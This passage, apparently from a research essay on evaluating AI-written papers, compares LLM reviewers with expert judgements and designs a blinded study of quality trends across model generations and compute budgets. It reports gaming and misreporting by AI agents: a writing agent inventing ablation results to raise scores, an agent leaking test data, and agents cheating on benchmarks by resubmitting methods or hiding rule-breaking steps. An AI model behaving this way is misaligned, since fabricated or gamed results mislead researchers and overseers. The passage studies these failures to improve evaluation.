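Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest average score, but DeepSeek Coder could write about 24 papers for the price of one of Claude's. A system that could reliably pick the best of those 24 might do better than one that writes a single paper with Claude. If the evaluator is unreliable, much of the apparent gain would come from picking papers it had overrated. How the models rank at equal cost therefore depends partly on how well the system can judge its own papers.

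There are several reasonable ways to equalise the budgets, and they answer different questions:

- Equal tokens shows which model makes better use of the text it generates, but a larger model does more computation for each token.
- Equal cost shows which model a research group should buy, but prices also depend on profit margins and can change overnight.
- Equal time matters to someone with a deadline, but it favours models running on faster hardware.

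The most informative option is to run each author model at several compute budgets and compare the score curves. If the newer model scores higher at every budget, the gain isn't just due to more inference compute. If the curves cross, which model is better depends on the compute budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) takes a related approach by analysing AI agents' Elo ratings per token.

### Spending the extra budget on writing alone

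In Baumann and colleagues' study, rewriting raised scores by an average of 0.45 points. This is more than half of the largest possible gain in The AI Scientist's compute plot, although the two studies used different reviewers and papers.

A study of inference compute therefore needs a group of papers where the extra compute goes only into writing. The system would first run a few experiments and save the results. It would then write three versions of the paper from those results, and the same final reviewer would score each version using the same amount of compute. The scores in this table are invented.

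| Version | Experiments | Writing | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 4 nodes | Standard | 3.2 |
| More experiments | 32 nodes | Standard | 3.9 |
| More writing | The same 4 nodes | Extra drafts and revisions, at the cost of 28 nodes | 3.6 |

In this example, extra experiments raise the score by 0.7 points, and using the same amount of compute to rewrite the paper raises it by 0.4. The 0.3-point difference is some evidence that the reviewer responds to the additional results. If both versions scored 3.9, better writing would have raised the score as much as running eight times as many experiments. The rise from 3.2 to 3.9 would then be poor evidence of better research, even though the larger compute budget had caused it.

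The writing-only version has to use its budget well, or the comparison will overstate the value of the experiments. Asking for more revisions may not be enough, since ten rounds of cosmetic editing had only a small effect in Hatzel and colleagues' test. The system should also be able to write many complete drafts and pick the best, using the same evaluator that picks nodes in the other version. Yamada and colleagues did something similar by hand for one of their workshop submissions, choosing it from 24 write-ups.

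The extra drafts also mustn't contain new results. A script could compare every number in the paper with the saved results, but a person or a separate model would have to check the claims, because a rewrite can exaggerate a finding without changing any numbers.

The AI Scientist's compute test may already hold the writing fairly constant, since Yamada and colleagues describe changing only the number of nodes. A writing-only version of the test would still show how many points the Automated Reviewer gives for presentation at each budget. It wouldn't detect leaks or other faults in the experiments, which could make the 32-node papers look better than they are. Someone would have to examine the code and logs to find those.

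## What do experts find when they check AI-written research themselves?

Several teams have had people read papers written by AI systems, and a few have also checked the code and results behind them. These judgements could confirm an automatic reviewer's ranking (better papers get higher scores), the level of its scores (a paper with a 4 deserves a 4) or a trend (newer models or bigger budgets produce better papers), but confirming one doesn't confirm the others.

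### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by the template-free version of The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it.

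The team had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful paper. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted this one, but Sakana AI acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers never did the final stage of review and could in theory have rejected it.

The result shows that the system can produce a paper good enough for a venue that accepts about 70% of submissions, but three papers are too few to estimate how often. With one success, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. If each paper had a 20% chance of success, at least one of the three would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49).

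Those rates would apply only to papers that people had selected. The team chose the three from 161 ideas, 30 attempts at experiments and 37 write-ups, checking that the ideas suited the workshop, the code worked and the formatting was correct. People didn't edit the papers, but the selection makes them a poor guide to the system's typical output.

The Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the bar when given its usual prompt, which sets the standard of a top conference. The team's researchers also reviewed the papers and concluded that none was good enough for the main ICLR conference. So they agreed with the LLM reviewer at least on which side of the bar the papers belonged, though they had helped build the system.

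This agreement is more informative than it looks, because the Automated Reviewer is lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected in 2025, so it would reject three such papers in a row only 11% of the time. The three papers may have been weaker than a typical ICLR reject.

The team then recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, and the Automated Reviewer accepted one of the three papers, the same one the workshop's reviewers had favoured. This is weak evidence that it can rank papers, since a random pick would match a third of the time. It is even weaker if the team adjusted the prompt after seeing the human scores. As in the earlier prompt tests, changing the wording was enough to turn a reject into an accept.

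### What the workshop reviewers missed

The successful paper tested a penalty meant to help a neural network combine simple operations into longer arithmetic expressions, and reported that the penalty didn't help. The team's review found that the paper described the penalty unclearly. The code applied it to the network's input embeddings (the numbers that represent each symbol), but readers could think it applied to the hidden states (the network's running memory). The workshop reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake.

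The team also found that about 57% of the test examples were also in the training data, because the program had drawn both sets from the same generator without removing duplicates. This is a serious problem for a paper about generalisation, because a network can get repeated examples right by memorising them. The workshop's reviewers couldn't see the overlap from the manuscript.

Yamada and colleagues closely examined another paper, on diffusion models, written by the template-based version. Its main numbers matched the experiment logs. However, it described a rise from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement, even though lower is better on that measure, and its explanation of why the method worked may have been wrong. The Automated Reviewer raised valid concerns, such as the use of only simple two-dimensional data. But the team judged that it had only partly identified the real shortcomings,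 and that recognizing them required knowledge of the field.

### Expert scores at Agents4Science

Agents4Science was an October 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes how three LLM reviewers scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4, without seeing the LLM reviews.

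| Reviewing model | Average score | Average distance from the expert's score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's scores were far from the experts'. Giving every paper a 3.5, the middle of the scale, would have been more accurate, because that score could be off by at most 2.5 points whatever scores the experts gave. In one review, Gemini called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the good results.

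The organisers had calibrated all three reviewers on papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025, refining the shared instructions to increase the correlation between the reviewers' scores and human scores. But correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so this calibration can't correct a reviewer that scores papers too high.

The distances also give a rough idea of how the experts scored the papers. If Gemini gave the higher score in nearly every case, as its flattering reviews suggest, the experts' average was about 3.3 or lower, since Gemini couldn't give more than a 6 (6 − 2.73 = 3.27). The three LLMs' combined average for the same papers was at least 4. Part of that gap comes from selecting papers for their high LLM scores, which favours papers that the LLMs overrated.

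Agents4Science doesn't show whether the LLM ranking was right. The experts didn't read the 174 papers with lower scores, and Bianchi and colleagues don't report a correlation between LLM and human scores for the other 79. The average correlation between pairs of LLM reviewers was 0.48, almost the same as Baumann and colleagues found on human-written papers. As in that study, the agreement could reflect shared errors as well as shared insight.

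### Higher scores and more invented results

Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published paper and its code, then tries to improve the method and write up the result. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) used it to produce 18 papers, six based on each of three published papers, and scored them with DeepReviewer, a 14-billion-parameter LLM reviewer. The 18 papers averaged 5.30 out of 10, and the three the team selected as best averaged 5.75. Three public papers by the second version of The AI Scientist averaged 2.75.

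An author who knew the field selected papers by reading them and checking their results and code. The choices broadly matched DeepReviewer's scores, except among the highest-scoring papers. In one group of six, the author chose a paper that scored 6 over two that scored 6.25 and 6.50. The two higher-scoring papers contained more hallucinated numbers and claims.

This is one group of papers, and Miyai and colleagues don't report whether hallucinations and scores rose together across all 18. But errors at the top of a ranking matter a lot when a system submits its highest-scoring paper, which in this group would have been a less truthful one.

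The team also saw how invented results can raise a score. When an AI reviewer criticised a paper during revision for having too few ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the score improved. Telling the agent not to invent results wasn't enough. Giving it detailed, well-organised summaries of the real experiments helped more, but two of the three selected papers still described experiments that the system had never run. These were in the ablations and analysis, where readers are less likely to notice them than in the main results.

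Some false gains came from the code instead. One project aimed to separate images of known categories from images of unknown ones. The standard test code processes the two kinds in separate batches, and the agent repeatedly wrote methods that normalised each batch using its own statistics. Because each batch contained only one kind of image, its statistics depended on the answer, which inflated the measured performance. According to Miyai and colleagues, experts in the field would recognise this mistake immediately, and none of the three selected papers relied on a method that leaked test data.

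Their comparison between systems is harder to interpret because no panel of experts scored the rival systems' papers alongside Jr. AI Scientist's. Its three-point lead over The AI Scientist comes only from DeepReviewer's scores. DeepReviewer gave none of The AI Scientist's three public papers more than 3.25. These are probably the workshop submissions, one of which received an average of 6.33 from the workshop's reviewers. The workshop's lower standards may explain much of the difference.

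### Experts grade answers to their own questions

Reviewers with only a few hours may not know a topic well enough to judge a paper about it. To address this, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had an author of each submission grade the agent's answer. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

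One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving unexpected kinds of data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and additional computing power for experiments.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tabular data paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
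| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agent handled the engineering without much trouble, running hundreds of experiments and fixing rented machines that kept crashing. Its research decisions were much worse. It tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly and then presented the failures as findings. In the tabular data paper, it tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed. The grader called this conclusion "a huge leap".

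The agent also had AI reviewers assess its drafts. Its own reviewer, which saw only the PDF, never recommended acceptance and mostly returned a "weak reject". The experts agreed that the papers should be rejected, but their verdicts were harsher. An external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The AI reviewers found many of the same problems as the experts, but listed the most damaging ones among many minor complaints.

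These results can't confirm a ranking because both papers were bad, and as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. It published the reviews and released the agent's paper and logs for one of the questions so that others could judge them.

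The study includes a small comparison of inference compute. In two pilot runs on the same questions, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning. The team thought the later runs, with extra-high reasoning, had much better writing and literature reviews, but the main research failures were the same in both sets of runs. If that impression is right, extra reasoning improved the parts of a paper that a reviewer can easily see more than it improved the research decisions. However, the original authors didn't grade the pilot papers, and the team knew which runs had used more reasoning.

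Agents also don't always use a bigger budget. Both main runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent, even though the papers hadn't met the agent's own standard. When the team repeated the tabular data task with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left to test its best idea at scale.

### Good ideas that don't work out

Both graders thought the agent's initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. Good ratings at that stage may not last, as Si, Hashimoto and Yang found in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). Experts had earlier rated an LLM's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. To test whether the LLM's ideas also led to better research, Si et al. had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from one of the two sources. Each spent more than 100 hours on the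 project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea had come from.

Ratings of the LLM's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. This closed the earlier gap, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on many measures. People did the experiments and writing for both groups, so an AI system's buggy code or poor prose didn't cause the larger drop.

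The experts who gave the first ratings may have been careful and still misjudged the proposals, because a proposal doesn't show whether an effect will be too small to matter or whether a simple baseline will work just as well. An LLM reviewer that agreed perfectly with those experts would have made the same mistake. Rising scores for research proposals, such as the Elo ratings of Google's AI co-scientist, are therefore weak evidence that the resulting research would be better.

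### Has anyone confirmed a trend?

None of these studies had blinded experts score papers from several model generations or compute budgets. Agents4Science compared reviewers, and the workshop test involved a single version of one system. Yamada and colleagues came closest for model generations when they ranked four author models, and their ranking partly matched the automatic scores. But they knew what they were comparing, and the models were released within a few months of each other. Kirgis and colleagues came closest for compute when they compared reasoning settings, but they weren't blinded either.

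Experts have mostly agreed with the low scores that some LLM reviewers give to fully automated papers, but that doesn't confirm an upward trend in research quality. Most of the expert checks covered only the latest output, so they can't show whether the LLM reviewer was equally accurate for papers by older models.

### Research with a measurable outcome

A test can measure some research results without anyone judging a paper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results.

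A separate program measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If training raises a score from 0.40 to 0.85, it closes 0.45 / 0.60 = 75% of the gap. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean penalises uneven results, so closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap gives 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method didn't count if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

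To check whether the agents' methods worked only on those benchmarks, Chen and colleagues tested the leading method for each behaviour on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. It beat the untrained model in all ten cases. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison in Petri, a test in which one AI model holds conversations with the target model and another grades them. Petri results also improved as scores on the agents' own benchmarks rose.

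Twenty-eight expert researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours, and the best agent method beat the best human proposal for all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. In a separate project, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

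Measurable outcomes don't remove every problem with automatic scoring. LLMs grade some of the benchmarks, as well as Petri. Chen and colleagues also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

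Claude Opus 4.8 powered both these successful agents and the ones whose papers the original authors rejected. The tasks differed in more than how easy they were to measure, but the different results are a reason not to assume that progress on one kind of research carries over to the other. In the successful project, people had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. The agents that wrote papers had to decide which evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach, and mistakes in those decisions can be hard to detect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such hard-to-supervise tasks could look convincing while containing systematic errors that both people and AI agents miss.

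## How would a study have to be designed for its trend to be believed?

Suppose a research group wants to know whether papers by automated systems improved between 2023 and 2026, and whether more inference compute makes them better. The group could run a blind comparison of several model generations and compute budgets, combining methods researchers have already tried separately.

### The same ideas for every author model and budget

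The group picks one author model per year from each of three developers, 12 in all. It gives every model the same 40 research ideas and three budgets (25, 50 and 100 nodes, counting every stage of the search). One paper for each combination of model, idea and budget makes 12 × 40 × 3 = 1,440 papers. With this crossed design, no model gets easier ideas than another, and the group can check whether extra compute helps newer models more than older ones.

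People should write the ideas and keep them unpublished until the runs end, so the models can't have read about them during training. The ideas should cover several fields, unlike the Waterbirds and CelebA papers behind The AI Scientist's two plots. Because people write the ideas, the study measures how well models carry out research. Testing whether newer models also have better ideas would take a separate set of papers.

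The prompts, paper template, search tools, hardware and time limit per node stay the same throughout. The author model does every job except the final review, so the study compares complete systems and nobody has to guess which part improved. Companies withdraw old models, so the group may have to use models with public weights for the early years.

The number of ideas comes from a power calculation. Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant difference when there really is one of a given size. For two groups of independent papers whose scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the number of papers each group needs to detect a difference of $\Delta$ is

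$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a half-point difference when scores have a standard deviation of one point, each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5², or about 63 papers. Yamada and colleagues had at most six papers per data point. With six per group, a study would detect a half-point difference less than 15% of the time, and the true difference would have to be about 1.6 points to give 80% power.

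Giving every model the same ideas reduces the number of ideas needed. If the idea accounts for 40% of the variance in scores, as in the earlier example, that part cancels when two models are compared on the same idea. The group then needs 0.6 × 63, or about 38 ideas, so 40 gives a small margin. This assumes that a good idea helps both models equally. To check, every model should run a few of the ideas twice, which shows how much of the remaining variation is luck.

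The AI Scientist's template-based mode costs $10 to $15 per paper, so 1,440 papers would cost about $14,000 to $22,000. Papers from the newest models or at the largest budget would probably cost more.

### Rules for failed runs and for the analysis

Some runs will end without a paper, and the trend depends on how the group handles them. Suppose an old model finishes papers for 20 of the 40 ideas and a new model finishes papers for all 40.

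| Treatment of failed runs | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Compare only the 20 ideas that both models finished | 3.2 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Give each failure a score of 1 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 1.3 |

The new model's average is lower in the first row than in the second because the first row includes the 20 harder ideas that only the new model finished. All three treatments are defensible, so the group should choose its main one before seeing any scores and report the other two as well.

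Baumann and colleagues point out that routine choices in configuring an LLM can create or hide a statistical effect. With several reviewers, prompts and ways of averaging to choose from, a group could find a false trend without meaning to. A plan registered in advance should therefore name the reviewing models, their prompts, the main comparison and the result that would count as success.

Georgantas did this for the AIPR test and reported two departures from the plan. One was to compute confidence intervals differently, because a simulation had shown that the planned intervals would miss the true value too often. A study can depart from its plan as long as readers can see what changed and why.

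### Several reviewers, and checks on the scale

Three LLM reviewers, one from each developer, score every paper, so differences in harshness between reviewers cancel. *CyclicJudge* (2026) uses this kind of crossed arrangement for LLM judges in general.

Each reviewer should also use several wordings of its instructions, because repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in the model's output and can't show how much the scores depend on the wording the researchers happened to choose. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. Its reliability was therefore a perfect 1.000, as it would have been for any judge that repeated its scores exactly, however bad those scores were.

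Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits the variation in scores by source and predicts how reliable other designs would be. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies it to LLM essay scoring, with every judge scoring every essay several times. Suppose real differences between papers make up 50% of the variance in single scores, disagreement between reviewers 20%, disagreement between wordings 10% and random noise 20%. Nine reviews per paper can then give quite different reliabilities:

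- With one reviewer and one wording, run nine times, only the noise shrinks, and the reliability is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 0.61.
- With three reviewers and three wordings, run once each, all three sources shrink, and the reliability is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.02) = 0.80.

If the author models and reviewers come from the same developers, the group can also estimate self-preference. Suppose developer A's reviewer gives A's papers an average of 4.2 and B's papers 3.6, while B's reviewer gives them 3.7 and 3.5. A's lead is 0.6 points with its own reviewer and 0.2 with B's. The difference of 0.4 is the two reviewers' self-preference added together, or 0.2 each if they are equally biased. Any preference that all three reviewers share, such as a taste for the prose of recent models, would not appear in this calculation.

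If the group replaces a reviewer in a later round, the new one has to score all the stored papers again, even if its scores correlate highly with the old one's. In the AIPR test, scores from GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.81 across 100 papers, just above the 0.8 that Georgantas had required in advance for using one in place of the other. But the correlation was only 0.52 among the lowest-scoring fifth of papers. That figure is imprecise, but this part of the scale matters most here because most machine-written papers are weak.

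An LLM reviewer can change even if its name stays the same, because the company may update the underlying model. To check whether the scoring scale has moved, a study can have its reviewers rescore anchor papers, which are papers of known standing, in every round. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions from one year to the next.

Suppose that a year later the group adds models from 2027, and their papers score 0.6 points higher than the 2026 papers did. If the average score of the anchor papers has also risen by 0.4, the reviewers must have become more lenient, because the anchor papers are the same. That leaves 0.2 points of the rise to explain. With 30 anchors and a standard deviation of 0.6 in their score changes, the standard error of the anchors' average shift is 0.11.

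The anchor papers should range from poor to excellent and include machine-written ones, because a change in the reviewer may not affect all papers equally. Some should stay unpublished so that later reviewers can't learn the papers' reputations from training data. Stable anchor scores show that the scale hasn't moved, but they don't show that it measures research quality.

Papers with planted flaws test whether the reviewers are equally good at spotting errors in old and new papers. In each round, the group makes flawed copies of 20 papers from every generation and has the reviewers score both versions. If a serious flaw lowers a 2023 paper's score by 0.6 points but a 2026 paper's by only 0.2, the reviewers are missing more in the newer papers, and part of the upward trend may come from that. People should confirm that each flaw is real, as Ebadian and colleagues did for a sample of theirs.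 The flaws should also be new each time, because models could learn a published set.

### All papers in one style

A natural way to deal with polished prose is to measure it, for example by length or formatting, and adjust the scores statistically. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why this doesn't work for pairwise comparisons. They suppose that the judge's preference for text $a$ over text $b$ depends on

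$$(\theta_a - \theta_b) + c\,(x_a - x_b)$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is 1 for elaborate prose and 0 for terse prose, and $c$ is the judge's taste for elaboration. If an elaborate text beats a terse one by one unit, it could be one unit better with $c$ = 0, or equally good with $c$ = 1. Every comparison has the same ambiguity, because adding any amount to the quality of all the elaborate texts and subtracting it from $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged.

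Collecting more data doesn't help. In 48 sets of judgements by real LLMs, every possible value of $c$ fitted equally well, even with 26 times as many comparisons. Adjustment methods produce an estimate only by assuming that quality and style are unrelated. If better texts also tend to be more elaborate, the adjustment removes real differences in quality. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, adjustment started to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration exceeded about 0.45, though this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 across setups. Direct scores have the same problem, because each paper's quality is unknown there too.

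A study can separate the effect of style from that of quality by showing the judge the same content in two styles. The quality is then equal by construction, so any difference in the verdicts comes from style. The group can have one fixed model rewrite all 1,440 papers in a single plain style, then score both the originals and the rewrites. The rewriting model should come from a fourth developer, so that it isn't related to any of the reviewers.

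If scores rise by 1.0 point from 2023 to 2026 for the original papers and by 0.7 for the rewritten ones, presentation accounts for about 0.3 points of the rise. This holds only if rewriting makes the papers equally well presented without changing the research. The group can test the first condition by asking people to guess a paper's year from its rewritten text. For the second, a script can compare the numbers in the two versions, and people can check a sample for new or exaggerated claims.

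Style may matter less with the best reviewers. When Xu and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of answers with equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every pair, while the strongest of the 15 judges showed no such bias. But those were short answers to factual questions. Baumann and colleagues still found gains from rewriting whole papers when recent models reviewed them.

### One statistical model for all the scores

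The group now has nine scores for each version of each paper, and those scores are related in many ways. A mixed-effects model can account for this. It estimates the trends together with separate terms for everything that makes some scores resemble each other:

$$S = \mu + \beta G + \gamma \log_2 B + \kappa K + u_{\text{idea}} + u_{\text{developer}} + u_{\text{model}} + u_{\text{paper}} + u_{\text{reviewer}} + e$$

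$G$ is the author model's release year, counted from 2023, and $B$ is the node budget. $\beta$ is the number of points gained per year, and $\gamma$ is the number gained each time the budget doubles. $K$ is 1 if the reviewer and the author model come from the same developer and 0 otherwise, so $\kappa$ is the average self-preference. Each $u$ raises or lowers all the scores that share an idea, a developer, an author model, a paper or a reviewer. $e$ is the remaining noise. An extra term could let the effect of compute differ between years.

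The paper term stops the analysis from treating nine reviews of one paper as nine papers, and the model term stops it from treating 120 papers by one author model as 120 models. Leaving out the model term would greatly understate the uncertainty in the yearly gain. Suppose author models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The 12 models' release years lie 1.5 or 0.5 years from their average, and the squared distances add up to 15. The standard error of the yearly gain is then at least 0.4 / √15 = 0.10. An analysis that treated all 1,440 papers as independent would put it at about 0.02, which would make weak evidence look very strong.

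With a standard error of 0.10, the study has 80% power only if scores rise by about 0.3 points a year, or 0.9 over the whole period. The 40 ideas are enough to detect a half-point difference between two particular models, but not a half-point trend across releases. More papers per model would barely help, but doubling the number of models to 24 would lower the detectable rise over the period to about 0.6. The true scatter may be larger than 0.4, because Llama-3.1 405B scored about a point and a half below GPT-4o.

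The compute trend doesn't have this weakness, because the study runs every author model at all three budgets. Differences between models cancel out, and the study in effect repeats the compute experiment 12 times.

### How a few expert scores correct many automatic ones

None of this shows that experts would agree with the LLM reviewers, so the group picks 20 papers at random from every combination of release year and budget, 240 in total, and has two experts assess each one. The experts don't know the author model, year or budget, and they read the rewritten version because the original prose could reveal that an early model wrote it. They first score the paper without its code and logs, as the LLM reviewers did. Then they examine the code and logs and record any serious faults.

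If each assessment takes four hours, this comes to 1,920 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Having experts read all 1,440 papers would take six years. Prediction-powered inference offers a compromise, in which a small number of expert scores correct a large number of automatic ones. The estimate for a group of papers is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i - Y_i\right)$$

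Here $f$ is an automatic score and $Y$ an expert score. The first part is the mean score of the $N$ papers with only automatic scores. The second part is the reviewer's mean error on the $n$ papers that experts also scored. Suppose 1,000 papers have a mean automatic score of 4.2. On another 60 papers, the automatic scores average 4.3 and the expert scores average 3.5, so the reviewer scores papers 0.8 points too high on average. The corrected estimate is 4.2 − 0.8 = 3.4.

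The estimate is right on average even if the LLM reviewer is badly biased, as long as the 60 papers are a random sample. The expert reviews at Agents4Science couldn't be used for this, because the organisers chose papers with high LLM scores. Confidence intervals that skipped the correction and treated a model's predictions as true values missed the real answer in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method.

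However, the correction also adds noise. If expert and automatic scores have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the LLM reviewer's errors vary as much as the expert scores do. Averaging the 60 expert scores alone would then be slightly more precise than correcting the average of the 1,000 automatic scores.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, $\lambda$, that determines how much the automatic scores count:

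$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n\right)$$

The bars denote averages over the $n$ or $N$ papers. A weight of 0 uses only the experts' scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same estimate to compare automatic metrics and notes that it is unbiased at any fixed weight. In the example, the best weight is about 0.47, which gives an estimate of 3.5 + 0.47 × (4.2 − 4.3) = 3.45.

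Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out how much this saves. With the best weight and a correlation of $\rho$ between automatic and expert scores, the expert scores are worth more than their actual number by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2\,\dfrac{N}{N+n}}$$

For 1,000 automatic and 60 expert scores, this gives:

| Correlation between automatic and expert scores | Factor | The 60 expert scores are worth |
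|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 79 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 112 |
| 0.9 | 4.24 | 254 |

Automatic scores would double the worth of the expert scores if their correlation with them were about 0.73, or 0.71 with unlimited automatic scores. At a correlation of 0.5, they multiply that worth by 1.31, and unlimited automatic scores would raise this factor only to 1.33. The planned study, with 60 expert scores and 300 others per release year, would have a factor of 1.26. The group should therefore spend any extra money on experts or a better reviewer, not on more automatic reviews.

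AIPR's correlations of 0.52 to 0.60 with human ratings are among the highest so far. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15, at which adding LLM scores to 60 expert scores would give about the same precision as 61 expert scores. The correlation may be lower than these figures among papers from the same year and compute budget, because they differ less in quality than a broad sample of conference submissions.

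Noise in the expert scores limits the gain too. If experts are as inconsistent as ARR's reviewers, the ceiling of 0.51 calculated earlier for one review per paper applies here, and using two experts per paper raises it to 0.64.

In the planned study, experts score papers on the same ideas in every year, so the analysis can use score differences between papers on the same idea. The LLM reviewer's differences should then correlate with the experts' differences. For example, if experts score the 2026 paper on an idea two points higher than the 2023 paper, the LLM reviewer's scores should show a similar gap. Chen and colleagues point out that the correlation between these differences can be much higher or lower than the correlation between the scores themselves, so a pilot study should measure it directly.

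### When the reviewer is no better than the author model

The savings in expert labels may be smallest for the newest author models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied evaluations in which each answer is either right or wrong. They proved that if the judge is no more accurate at judging than the evaluated model is at its task, no unbiased correction can make the expert labels more informative than twice as many expert labels used alone, however many automatic verdicts are added.

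A judge that is right 90% of the time is of limited help when only 10% of the answers are wrong, because its own errors are as common as the ones it is looking for. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge gives the wrong verdict 100 times. The judge helps most if it catches all 100 wrong answers and its mistakes are all false alarms, in which case only half of the 200 answers it flags are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, so using the verdicts alongside expert labels is worth at most as much as having 1 / (1 − 0.44) = 1.8 times as many labels. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and raises 50 false alarms, the factor falls to about 1.25.

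Dorner and colleagues extended the limit to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, though only for prediction-powered estimates. They tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker model, and was often well below two.

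The result doesn't apply directly to review scores, because experts rate papers on a scale and nobody can say what share of papers an author model gets "right". The limit also loosens if judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the author model could make a set of expert labels as useful as one up to four times its size. The tests with planted flaws give little reason to assume that reviewers are far ahead of author models, though finding a flaw in a paper may well be easier than writing a flawless one.

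A weaker judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets those 80 questions right and 5 of the other 20, while model B gets the 80 right and 15 of the other 20. On those 20, the judge marks every correct answer wrong and every wrong answer correct, so it gives A 95 and B 85, although B is the better model. Something similar could happen if a reviewer accepted a common but faulty practice and took points off papers by newer models that avoided it.

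### Why every generation and budget needs expert scores

Having experts score only the newest papers and applying the same correction to all the others would cost less, but it would remove only the error that all the papers share. That error cancels in a comparison anyway.

| | 2023 papers | 2026 papers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean automatic score | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
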